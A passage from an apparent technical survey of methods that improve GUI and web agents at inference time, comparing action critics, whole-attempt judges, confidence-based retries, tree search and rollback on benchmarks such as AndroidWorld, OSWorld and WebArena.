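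It is surprising that strong general models score below chance, but one example from this source suggests a reason. The wrong call copies files by giving their full path. Most systems allow this, but this tool requires the agent to change to the right folder first. A critic has to know such rules, and websites also have many of them.

Li and colleagues also used several critics to choose among eight samples on two of the underlying benchmarks. Critics that were more accurate on the test cases improved the agent more, and those below 50% accuracy often made it worse. A developer can therefore use a few hundred labelled pairs to screen out a bad critic before letting it control an agent.

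### Drawing each action on the screenshot

Most critics read an action as text, such as a click at (412, 1088), so they have to work out what is at that position before they can judge the click. Fan and colleagues designed Bel to remove this difficulty.

1. The agent's model produces its greedy action and eight samples. The scaffold merges actions of the same type if their text matches and their points fall in the same cell of a 100 × 100 grid.
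2. For each distinct candidate with a position, the scaffold draws a translucent red circle at that point on a separate copy of the screenshot. It describes other actions, such as scrolling, in words and leaves the screenshot unmarked.
3. A decision model called Jev, which returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, reads the instruction, the history, the action and the screenshot. The score $p_k$ is the probability it gives to the answer that candidate $k$ is correct and should be executed.
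4. The scaffold keeps the greedy action unless its score is low and another candidate's is higher.

If $p_{\text{greedy}}$ is the score of the greedy action $a_{\text{greedy}}$, and $p_{\text{best}}$ is the highest score, which belongs to candidate $a_{\text{best}}$, the rule is

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_{\text{best}} & \text{if } p_{\text{greedy}} < \tau \text{ and } p_{\text{best}} \ge p_{\text{greedy}} + m\\ a_{\text{greedy}} & \text{in all other cases}\end{cases}$$

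For the agent GUI-R1-3B, the threshold $\tau$ is 0.8 and the margin $m$ is 0. If the greedy action scores 0.30 and another candidate scores 0.85, the scaffold switches. If the scores are 0.82 and 0.95, it keeps the greedy action, which is probably already right. Fan and colleagues chose both values on one set of phone tasks and kept them for the other screen tests. Varying the margin changed the results by less than half a point on average, and the margin is also 0 for GUI-R1-7B. They tried 45 combinations of the two values, and all of them beat the greedy action for each of the three smaller agents.

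### Bel compared with votes and other critics

The first comparison uses the same six sets of recorded steps and nine candidates per step as the earlier voting test. GUI-Critic-R1 is a model trained to spot wrong screen actions before they are executed. The two Qwen judges are general-purpose models with a prompt. All three models are given the same red circles as Jev. CATTS again uses the agent's own model as its arbiter. The numbers are average step success.

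| Selector | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy action | 60.7% | 65.4% | 46.7% |
| Majority vote | 61.5% | 65.5% | 48.3% |
| CATTS | 61.7% | 65.9% | 51.8% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 61.9% | 66.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B judge | 62.5% | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B judge | 62.8% | 66.8% | 54.3% |
| Bel | 65.4% | 68.2% | 58.8% |

Bel gained 2.8 to 12.1 points over the greedy action. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, came partly from replacing the model's many malformed answers. On steps where its greedy answer was well formed, Bel raised success from 58.5% to 65.1%, and this 6.6-point gain is still larger than either GUI-R1 model's.

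Multimodal-Mind2Web, the set of recorded web tasks, is closer to a web agent's work and is stricter, requiring a click to land inside the right element. Fan and colleagues did not tune any selector on it. They added two more trained critics: ICM-r2, which learned from phone tasks, and the verifier from the GUI-Actor system, which only judges whether a click lands on the intended spot.

| Selector | GUI-R1-3B | GUI-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
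|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy action | 38.0% | 47.8% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.5% | 49.8% | 20.4% |
| CATTS | 42.3% | 48.4% | 21.1% |
| GUI-Actor verifier | 35.9% | 45.3% | 26.6% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 39.3% | 48.5% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B judge | 41.1% | 49.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B judge | 46.0% | 49.5% | 28.4% |
| ICM-r2 | 45.3% | 50.3% | 30.8% |
| Bel | 50.8% | 53.5% | 32.5% |
| Perfect selector | 63.2% | 68.1% | 38.2% |

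Bel closed 28% to 70% of the gap between the greedy action and a perfect selector, while a majority vote closed 6% to 18%. The trained critics did worse than Bel. With both GUI-R1 models, GUI-Critic-R1 did worse than a majority vote, and GUI-Actor's verifier did worse than using no selector. Checking that a click hits its target doesn't establish that the target is the right one for the task.

Bel's advantage over region voting almost disappears with a much larger agent. With Qwen3-VL-235B, Bel scored 73.0% on the six test sets and region voting scored 72.7%. On the recorded web tasks, they scored 60.9% and 60.7%. Bel still beat the greedy action by four to five points, but voting, which needs no critic, beat it by only slightly less. These results come from one large model, so they don't establish that voting catches up with critics in general. Still, the gains for small agents may not carry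 over to the strong models that developers use now.

### Is it the drawing or the critic?

Fan and colleagues tested what the red circle contributes by removing it for GUI-R1-3B. When Jev received the action as text without the screenshot, only a little of the gain remained. With the screenshot and the click's coordinates, the gain was larger, but still significantly smaller than with the circle. The style of the mark made almost no difference. Circles of half or double the size, an outline and a green circle all gave gains of 4.4 to 4.9 points on the five test sets not used for tuning, compared with 4.6 for the standard mark.

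But the drawing can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen judges were given the same circles and improved GUI-R1-3B by only about two points. One reason may be that the larger judge's scores are too coarse to rank similar candidates. When asked for a probability from 0 to 100, it gave 95 for 56% of the candidates. Jev's scores separate right candidates from wrong ones better. On steps that had both, its top choice was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the smaller Qwen judge and 49.0% for GUI-Critic-R1.

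Bel mostly corrected wrong kinds of action or wrong elements, and seldom wrong text. On long phone tasks, the mistake it corrected most often was stopping too early. In one tablet example, the agent was about to tap "Search" while the destination was still Beijing instead of Rome. The tap looks reasonable as text, and only the screenshot shows that it comes too soon. Every other selector in the first table allowed it, but Bel chose to open the destination field first.

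Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that Fan and colleagues reached through an API, so outsiders can't inspect its weights or check whether its training data included the public test sets. Three checks make it unlikely that memorised answers explain the gain. Bel also worked on screens generated during live runs, Jev's accuracy on a separate test of single steps fell from 73.5% to 57.6% without the screenshot, and adding a grey border around the screenshots left most of the gain intact. Developers still depend on TypeSafe AI to keep the model unchanged, and they have to send it a screenshot at every step, which may be unacceptable for pages with private data.

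### From recorded steps to live tasks

For step success on the six mixed test sets, a click counts as correct if it falls within 14% of the screen from the recorded point, so a click on a different button can count. The measure excludes steps where the right action is to stop, wait or go back. Like any test on recordings, it also doesn't account for alternative routes or the later effects of an error.

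A modest gain in step accuracy can still matter over a whole task. With Bel, GUI-R1-3B got every recorded step right in 11.2% of tasks on one phone test set, up from 8.6%. *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025) reports a 3.4% improvement in step accuracy on static screens and an increase of around 33% in live task success.

Fan and colleagues therefore ran Bel live with two other agents on AndroidWorld's phone tasks and MiniWoB++'s small web tasks. They ran each task three times and kept the thresholds from GUI-R1-3B. Bel completed significantly more tasks than both the greedy action and a majority vote in all four settings. In the table, an overruled stop is a step where the greedy action would have ended the task, another candidate was available, and Bel continued.

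| Agent and benchmark | Lead over majority vote, 95% interval | Steps where Bel changed the greedy action | Stops overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | 6.6 to 13.5 points | 51% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MiniWoB++ | 5.4 to 15.6 points | 39% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AndroidWorld | 2.9 to 11.5 points | 23% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MiniWoB++ | 0.7 to 10.1 points | 27% | 92% |

Bel intervened far more often than a vote did. The vote changed at most 10% of the greedy actions and seldom prevented a stop. In one MiniWoB++ task, the agent was about to press "Submit" without ticking a requested word. Jev gave that action a low score, the scaffold ticked the word first, and the task succeeded.

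The Qwen3-VL-8B judge changed the agent's action even more often than Bel, on 29% to 57% of steps. Bel completed more tasks than the judge in all four settings, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, where Bel led by 6.5 points. An open judge with marked screenshots may therefore be a reasonable substitute for developers who can't use Jev. These live results are the best evidence for critics over voting, but they come from phone apps and tiny web pages. Nobody has repeated the comparison on full websites such as those in WebArena.

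### Turning a predicted page into a score

Many of Web-Shepherd's errors came from misjudging what an action would do. A world model, which predicts the page that would follow an action, addresses this directly. If $W$ is the world model and $J$ a judge that rates the predicted page for the user's instruction $I$, the score of action $a$ is

$$c(a) = J\big(W(o,a),\, I\big)$$

This adds a second possible source of error, because a good judge will give a wrong score if the predicted page is wrong.

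In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), Shen, Hu and colleagues built this into an agent called WAC. Its world model is a language model that describes the next page in words. The judge answers a fixed set of questions about that description, and the answers give the action a score of 0 if it would fail, 0.5 if it would complete part of the task, and 1 if it would complete all of it. The scaffold executes the highest-scoring action if its score reaches a threshold. With only three possible scores, any four candidates include a tie, so this scale is better at rejecting bad actions than at ranking good ones.

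The experiment compared WAC with a plain agent and WebDreamer, an earlier method that also simulates each candidate action but must always execute one. All three used the same model, Qwen3-VL-Plus.

| Method | VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 22.7% | 12.7% |
| WebDreamer | 22.7% | 14.7% |
| WAC | 24.5% | 16.0% |

VisualWebArena resembles WebArena but has tasks that require looking at images. WAC solved about four more tasks than WebDreamer on both VisualWebArena and Online-Mind2Web, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It beat the plain agent by about four tasks on VisualWebArena and ten on Online-Mind2Web, and the ten-task lead is only slightly more than one standard error. Simulation looked more useful with another model, GLM-4.5V. On 56 tasks from a classified ads site, the plain agent solved 12, WebDreamer 19 and WAC 21.

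### When the predicted screen copies the current one

A world model can produce the next screen itself instead of describing it in words. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested two such models in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*. One writes code that renders the next screen, and the other generates a picture of it. A separate model then picks an action based on the predicted screens. Both methods lowered step success for all four agents tested on both sets of recorded phone tasks, by up to 8.6 points.

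The predicted screens often stayed close to the current screen even when the real next screen was very different, which Yu and colleagues call the identity shortcut. As the real change grew larger, the shortcut became more frequent and step success fell. If the predicted screens for two different taps both look like the current one, the judge has little basis for choosing between the taps.

Their alternative does not draw anything. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B reads the screenshot, the goal, the history and all the candidates, and condenses them into a vector $h$. For candidate $k$, with a vector $w_k$ that stands for its number in the list, the probability of being the right choice is

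$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k^\top h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top h}}$$

During training, the model learns to give a high probability to the action in the recording. From the same $h$, it also has to predict a vector $\hat z$ that represents the next screenshot. The extra training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat z \cdot z_{\text{next}}/\kappa}}{e^{\hat z \cdot z_{\text{next}}/\kappa} + \sum_{n} e^{\hat z \cdot n/\kappa}}$$

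where $z_{\text{next}}$ represents the real next screenshot, $\kappa$ is a constant, and the vectors $n$ represent the current screenshot and screenshots from other steps. The loss is small only if the prediction is close to the real next screen and far from the others, so copying the current screen no longer pays. When the agent runs, the scaffold drops the prediction and uses only the scores $p_k$.

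On AndroidWorld, the three methods gave the following success rates.

| Agent | Alone | Next screen as code | Next screen as image | Latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 54.5% | 56.3% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 15.2% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.7% | 28.6% | 33.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.0% | 43.8% | 38.4% | 46.4% |

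The latent model helped all five agents, by 4.5 to 12.5 points. The scores correspond to 112 tasks, so each gain is between five and 14 tasks. Several of the gains could be chance individually, but it is harder to attribute all five to chance. For GPT-5.6, the results on recordings and live tasks again differed. The latent model lowered its step success by 1.3 points on one set of recordings but raised its live success by 7.1 points.

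Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to pick the recorded action, not from prediction. When Yu and colleagues trained the Qwen3-VL-8B selector only to pick that action, success on AndroidWorld rose from 27.7% to 36.4%. Training it to predict the next screen as well raised success to 38.2%, and adding the loss that penalises copying raised it to 40.2%. Prediction therefore accounts for less than four of the 12.5 points gained, or about four tasks. The latent model is mainly a trained critic, and Yu and colleagues did not compare it with a vote over the same candidates.

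### When no candidate is right

Every selector discussed so far chooses from a fixed list. The probability of executing a right action is the product of two factors:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{some candidate is right}) \times P(\text{selector picks it} \mid \text{some candidate is right})$$

On the recorded web tasks, GUI-R1-3B proposes at least one right candidate on 63.2% of steps, and Bel picks a right one on about 80% of those, which gives an overall score of 50.8%. Thus 12.4 points are lost to wrong choices and 36.8 to steps without a right candidate. The same two losses are 14.6 and 31.9 points for GUI-R1-7B, and 5.7 and 61.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The losses from missing candidates are somewhat overstated, because about 6% of the steps had no screenshot or no target in view, and the scoring rejects valid alternatives. Even so, better candidates would help these small agents more than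 a better critic would.

The same limit appears in live runs when the agent stops too early. When Bel chose among Qwen3-VL-8B's candidates on AndroidWorld, the greedy action would have ended the task on 248 steps. On 154 of those steps, every other sample also proposed stopping, so Bel could only choose to stop.

Drawing more samples raises the first factor, but slowly if the samples share a mistake. Bel's gain grew as the number of samples rose to eight, but was no larger with 16. Another approach is to tell the agent's model what is wrong with its candidates. In WAC, if no candidate reaches the threshold, the scaffold returns the low-scoring actions with the judge's reasons, and the model proposes new ones. The best earlier candidates stay on the list. After a set number of rounds, the scaffold executes the action with the highest score so far, even if it is below the threshold.

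On the 56 classified-ads tasks, adding this loop to WebDreamer raised the number solved from 18 to 19. Having the world model advise the agent before the agent made its proposals raised it to 20. A gain of one task is too small to show whether either change works. WAC also solved 20 tasks when it began each step with a single proposal and relied on feedback for alternatives. Shen and colleagues suggest that feedback could partly replace sampling, though the test is very small.

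Web-Shepherd can also give feedback. In a separate test on WebArena-Lite, the agent revised its action whenever the score was lower than at the previous step. GPT-4o-mini solved 46 of the 165 tasks with the larger critic and 44 with the smaller one, up from 39. Choosing among five candidates had worked better, with 57 tasks solved using the larger critic and 53 using the smaller. Kim and colleagues note that earlier work had found such feedback unhelpful or even harmful.

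Feedback also passes the critic's errors on to the model that proposes actions. If a critic wrongly gives a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the right product, its feedback will also steer the model away from proposing scrolls. A fair test would give one agent a round of feedback, let another use the same number of model calls for extra samples, and compare how often each agent's candidate actions include a right one.

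## When is it better to sample whole attempts or to backtrack?

A web agent that chooses among candidate actions before each step follows a single path. If it starts on a needlessly difficult route, a good selector can only improve the steps along that route. To try several routes, the agent can carry out the whole task several times and keep the best attempt, or it can search a tree of pages by trying an action, looking at the result and going back if another branch looks better. With both methods, the agent judges real pages instead of predictions, but it also executes actions that it later discards.

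| Method | What the environment must allow | What the judge assesses | Actions that reach the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection before each action | Nothing special | Proposed actions | Only the chosen ones |
| Whole attempts | A fresh copy of the starting state for each attempt | Finished attempts | All actions in all attempts |
| Tree search | A return to earlier pages | Unfinished attempts | All actions on every branch it explores |

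Sampling whole attempts suits tasks on virtual machines, which developers can copy, and questions that the agent can answer by reading alone. Backtracking is more attractive when an early mistake would waste a long attempt, provided the agent can return to the earlier page.

### Comparing finished desktop attempts

The best evidence for whole attempts comes from desktop tasks. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3 up to ten times per task and built Behavior Judge to pick one run. A single run can contain a hundred screenshots, most of them irrelevant, so the method shortens the runs before comparing them.

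1. For each action, a vision model receives the screenshots from before and after it. If the action is a click, the scaffold marks its position on the first image and adds an enlarged crop of the same spot from the second.
2. The model writes down what the action changed. These facts, together with the first and last screenshots of the run, form a "behavior narrative".
3. A judge reads the narratives of all the runs in one prompt, cites the facts that distinguish them, and picks one run.

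On 361 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, with a limit of 100 steps, the success rates were as follows.

| Model running the agent | One attempt | Ten attempts and a judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, five attempts each | not reported | 72.6% |

The 72.6% score was a record in February 2026, and it exceeded the benchmark's human score of 72.36% by less than one task. The previous best was 63.4%, from GTA1, which selects before each action. Much of that lead comes from the better agent, since Agent S3 reached 62.6% with the same model and no selection. Still, ten attempts added 7.3 points to GPT-5's score, while GTA1 gained only about two points from eight proposals per step with an older model.

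In a series with fewer attempts, the success rate was 64.7% with two attempts, 66.1% with three, 68.0% with four and 66.9% with five. The standard error of each score is about 2.5 points, so we can't tell from these figures which number of attempts is best. When the total number of steps was small, a single long attempt did better than several short ones, which ran out of steps before finishing.

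### Why grading each attempt separately did badly

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also adapted Xue and colleagues' web judge. The adapted judge scored each attempt from 1 to 5, and the scaffold kept the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. With ten GPT-5 Mini attempts per task, this method reached 50.4%, barely above the 49.8% average of single attempts. A judge that compared the attempts side by side reached 56.0% from screenshots alone and 60.2% from behavior narratives. Describing each screenshot separately gave 56.8%, so describing changes, as the narratives do, seems to matter.

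For 159 tasks, GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures, and the judge picked a success on 78.4% of them. Based on the published figures, a random pick would have succeeded on about 62% of these tasks, and a perfect selector would have reached about 79% on the whole benchmark. The judge captured a little under half of the possible gain over random picking. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues checked the 35 choices that the benchmark had marked wrong, they accepted most of them and put the judge's accuracy at 92.8%. This is probably too high, because they describe no similar check of the choices marked right.

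Most of the remaining errors came from false statements in the narratives. In one photo-editing task, the vision model missed the minus sign in "−17". In other cases, the judge preferred a failed run with many plausible clicks to a successful run that used a short script.

More varied attempts didn't always raise the success rate. A mixture of four models had the highest coverage in the comparison, solving 80.5% of the tasks at least once, but the attempts the judge chose succeeded on only 68.4%. Four attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 alone had lower coverage, 74.5%, but a higher success rate, 69.9%. Using a stronger model for selection did raise the success rate. Ten attempts by an open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, had an average success rate of 33.3%. Selection raised this to 40.9% when Qwen wrote the narratives and judged them, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both.

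### Retrying only when the agent is unsure

Running every task ten times wastes computation on tasks the agent solves on the first attempt. For questions that require searching the web, *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's confidence to decide whether to try again. The agent ends each attempt with an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 100. If the score reaches a threshold, the scaffold returns the answer. Otherwise, it starts another attempt. If none of ten attempts reaches the threshold, it returns the answer with the highest score.

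The threshold comes from a separate set of practice questions. If $A$ is the accuracy on all of them and $A_{\ge\tau}$ the accuracy on those answered with a confidence of at least $\tau$, the rule picks

$$\tau^* = \min\left\{\tau : \frac{A_{\ge\tau}-A}{A} \ge \frac{k}{100}\right\}$$

If overall accuracy is 30% and $k$ is 20, for example, the threshold is the lowest confidence above which at least 36% of the answers are right. Stated confidence can separate good answers from bad ones without being a true probability. When DeepSeek-V3.1 reported 90 to 94% confidence, only about 53% of its answers were right, but accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence and more than twice the average above 95%.

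The table gives accuracy and the average number of attempts on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b | Attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Majority vote | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% | 10 | 38.7% | 10 |
| BrowseConf, starting afresh | 52.1% | 3.8 | 41.3% | 5.7 |
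| BrowseConf, avoiding earlier answers | 54.5% | 3.9 | 41.8% | 5.7 |
| Perfect selector | 70.3% | 10 | 68.6% | 10 |

BrowseConf matched or beat both votes with 43% to 62% fewer attempts. Ou and colleagues describe this as a large saving in tokens, but they report the saving in attempts. The saving in tokens could be smaller if the questions that need several attempts also need longer attempts.

The version that asks for a different answer each time can rule out a correct answer that was given with low confidence. On a Chinese counterpart of the benchmark, it lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy to 54.3%, compared with 59.2% for starting afresh and 59.9% for a majority vote.

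### The ceiling set by an imperfect judge

More attempts make it more likely that one is right, but also give the judge more chances to accept a wrong one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this caps the gain, however much computation is available.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the scaffold keeps trying until the judge accepts an attempt or $N$ attempts have failed to convince it. As in the earlier discussion of scorers, $m$ is the share of successes that the judge misses and $f$ the share of failures that it passes. The judge accepts an attempt with probability $s = (1-m)p + f(1-p)$, and the scaffold returns a right result with probability

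$$P_N = \frac{(1-m)p}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]$$

The bracket approaches one as $N$ grows, but the fraction in front, which is the share of accepted attempts that are right, stays the same.

The table compares a task that the agent solves 40% of the time with one that it solves 5% of the time. In both cases, a hypothetical judge rejects 10% of successful attempts and accepts 15% of failed ones.

| Maximum attempts | 40% task, perfect judge | 40% task, this judge | 5% task, right result | 5% task, wrong result |
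|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 4.5% | 14% |
| 3 | 78% | 67% | 11% | 35% |
| 5 | 92% | 76% | 16% | 49% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% | 21% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 24% | 76% |

On the easier task, five attempts give most of the possible gain, and the success rate never exceeds 80%. On the hard task, ten attempts raise the chance of a correct result from 4.5% to 21%, but they also raise the chance of accepting a wrong one from 14% to 66%. If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is better not to try the hard task at all.

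Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in programming. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's basic tests, then checked them with a much larger set of tests. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. Easy problems produced an accepted program early, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where accepted programs were more often wrong. Accepted programs were also more often wrong when they came from weaker models. In some cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a strong model.

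Stroebl and colleagues tested only programming and left web agents to future work. The formula applies to any task with a judge that accepts or rejects, but the size of the problem depends on $f$, which varies between judges and tasks.

Later work suggests that the ceiling matters little when attempts are few. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most $N$ times their average rate. With five attempts, a judge that passes 1% of failures therefore lowers the success rate by at most five percentage points compared with a judge that passes none. The paper also notes that repeated verdicts on the same attempt are not independent. A judge that overlooks a missing filter once may overlook it every time, so asking it five times may not raise the ceiling. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the loss depends on the agent's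 coverage as well as the judge's errors, so a better judge doesn't help on a task where every attempt fails.

It may also help to compare attempts instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Behavior Judge, which compares them, did ten points better than scoring each attempt separately. This suggests that comparison helps, because an attempt that looks acceptable alone may look worse next to one that did the job properly. The formula for $P_N$ doesn't cover such comparisons. They still fail when a wrong attempt looks better than a right one, as in the tasks where a long narrative of clicks was chosen over a short script.

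### Searching a tree of pages

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) presented the first search method to improve success on realistic web tasks. The method is a best-first search, which always continues from the most promising page found so far.

1. The scaffold takes the page with the highest priority from a list of unexplored pages. A vision model rates it 20 times as a success (1), a failure that is on the right track (0.5) or a failure (0), and the average is its score.
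2. If the score passes a threshold, or the search has used its budget, the agent goes to the best page found.
3. If not, the agent's model proposes 20 actions. The scaffold executes the five most frequent ones, going back to the same page before each, and adds the resulting pages to the list.
4. The search then repeats from the first step.

The scaffold backtracks by resetting the website and replaying every action that led to the earlier page. The browser's back button would be faster, but it can lose typed text and the scroll position.

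With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, Koh and colleagues compared search with repeating the whole task and keeping the attempt that the same model scored highest. A single attempt solved 24.5% of the tasks. Choosing among whole attempts levelled off at about 30% after seven runs, while search reached 32.0% with a budget of five pages and 37.0% with 20. Searching five pages took about as much computation as five attempts, so search had only a small lead for the same amount of computation. Search reached 43.5% when the benchmark's verdicts replaced the model's scores, so more accurate scores could have improved the results further.

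*EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger lead for tree search on 234 tasks from a classified ads site. At the largest budgets tested, tree search solved 47.5% of the tasks, while choosing the best of several attempts solved 38.9%. However, the search agent also kept notes from earlier tasks and used a debate between models to score pages, so backtracking may account for only part of the difference.

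### Why naive search can make an agent worse

Koh and colleagues could reset their websites, but an agent on a live site can't undo a published post by reloading the page. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) added safeguards for such actions and tested them one after another with GPT-4o on its 155-task version of WebArena-Lite. Each row in the table adds a feature to the one above.

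| Agent | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step, invalid actions rejected | 53.55% | 83 |
| Several varied candidates, duplicates merged | 54.84% | 85 |
| Naive tree search | 51.61% | 80 |
| Handling of destructive actions, and checkpoints | 51.61% | 80 |
| New selection rule | 58.71% | 91 |
| Trial replay in a second tab | 60.00% | 93 |

Naive search reduced the number of solved tasks by five. Handling destructive actions and adding checkpoints didn't change the total, but it changed which sites the agent succeeded on. On the forum, where agents publish posts, naive search had cut the number of solved tasks from 12 to eight, and the safeguards brought it back to 12. With the same safeguards, the number of solved map tasks fell from 16 to 12. The map site is read-only, so that fall must come from the checkpoints or from chance. A score on 155 tasks has a standard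 error of about four percentage points, so the rise from 80 to 91 tasks is more informative than any of the smaller changes.

WebOperator treats an action as destructive if it changes stored data, for instance by submitting a form or deleting an item. Before a click, it checks whether the target is a button and whether its label suggests something harmless, such as "search" or "back". After the click, it reads the browser's network traffic and counts the action as destructive if a request sent or deleted data rather than only fetching it. After a destructive action, it discards all earlier pages and starts a new tree from the current one.

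The selection rule puts safe actions early and postpones destructive ones. It also delays actions that would end the task until they look promising. To return to an earlier page, the scaffold opens the nearest page it can restore from its URL and replays only the remaining steps. It does this in a second tab and abandons the backtrack if a page no longer matches its saved copy.

These safeguards protect the search more than the user. Only about 37% of the actions that the first check flagged were destructive, so the agent often postpones harmless clicks. The network check is more reliable, but it runs after the click. Dihan and colleagues also acknowledge that the replay may always fail on pages that change constantly, which leaves the agent with an ordinary run without backtracking.

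### Going back only when something has gone wrong

Best-first search can also leave a good path too soon. A page halfway along the right path may show no sign of the final answer, so it gets a low score and the search jumps elsewhere. *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method on live websites. After each action, a model decides whether to continue or go back. If it goes back, it chooses an earlier step, and the browser opens the address saved at that step.

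| Model and benchmark | One-way run | Best-first search | Explicit rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o, 100 tasks | 38.5% | 32.8% | 43.5% |

Rollback scored highest in all five rows, beating a one-way run by 2.3 to 6.2 points. Best-first search scored lower than a one-way run in three of them. The scores are averages over three runs, and some vary by as much as four points between runs, so rollback's consistent lead is stronger evidence than its lead in any single row. With GPT-4o, rollback changed pages 3.5 times per task, compared with seven times for best-first search. One-way agents got stuck and had to work their way back in 19% of cases, compared with 7% for agents with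 rollback.

Opening a saved URL is quick, but it doesn't restore a half-completed form or undo a change on the server. The method therefore suits tasks that mostly involve finding information.

### A stronger tree search for desktop tasks

On a virtual machine, an agent can search more thoroughly. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026), in *Agent Alpha*, used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows one branch from the start, adds new actions at its end and updates the scores along the way. At each state it follows the action $a$ with the highest value of

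$$M_a + c\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_a+1}}$$

where $M_a$ is the highest score found so far on the branch that starts with $a$, $n_a$ is the number of visits to that branch, $n$ is the number of visits to all branches from that state, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that look good, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely tried.

With GPT-5 Mini, Agent Alpha solved 64.3% of OSWorld tasks, while Agent S3 with three whole attempts solved 54.3%. Agent Alpha's search took 3.6 times as long on the tasks it solved, so this comparison favours Agent Alpha. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had earlier reached 60.2% with the same model and ten attempts. The four-point gap between that result and Agent Alpha's is between two separate studies, and could be due to chance or to differences in their set-ups. Agent Alpha's best score, 77.3%, passed the earlier record of 72.6%,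 but it used a newer model, GPT-5.2.

The judge mattered here too. Scoring alternative actions separately instead of together lowered success from 64.3% to 58.0%. Averaging the scores on a branch instead of keeping the highest lowered it to 45.4%, apparently because poor continuations pulled down the average even when one was good. Tang and colleagues list errors in restoring earlier states, even on a virtual machine, among the main remaining causes of failure.

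### Purchases and sent messages

If a task ends with a click on "Place order", five complete attempts would place five orders, and a tree search would have to place one to see the next page. Koh and colleagues use this example and propose a classifier that blocks such actions during the search. Zhang and colleagues say that payments and emails need special handling.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that attempts can interfere with each other through a shared mailbox or shopping cart, even when each runs on its own virtual machine. If five attempts log in to the same shop account and each adds a wireless mouse to the cart, the cart ends up with five mice.

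If the scaffold selects an action before executing it, it can compare "Place order" with correcting the delivery address repeatedly without doing either. An agent could therefore backtrack freely while it looks for the right product, then switch to choosing among proposed actions once it reaches the checkout. Repeating the click could place a second order, so if the browser times out after the first click, the agent has to check the order history before it clicks again.

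## What does splitting a web task into subtasks gain?

Task decomposition has produced some of the largest gains in this field and some of the largest losses. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) raised an agent's success rate on long browsing tasks from 8.5% to 34.0%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that every way of splitting it tested lowered success in a crafting game. The effect depends largely on whether the task has parts that an agent can finish separately, and on whether the scaffold can change the plan once the agent has seen the pages.

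### Two reasons to split

A model that handles only one subtask gets a shorter prompt. When Oyamada and colleagues tested a scaffold that keeps every page, the input grew by roughly 2,850 tokens per step. At that rate, a single 40-step session would end with about 114,000 tokens in its prompt, while four ten-step sessions would each end with about 28,500, plus any notes from earlier sessions. A new session also starts without the record of earlier mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, having that record in the prompt made models less accurate. Deleting old pages from the prompt can provide part of this benefit without splitting the task.

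The other reason is that a subtask has an end, where the scaffold can check the result before the agent builds on it. Suppose a task has $k$ subtasks, the agent completes each with probability $q$, and a perfect check allows one retry of each failed subtask. The success rates without and with the checks are

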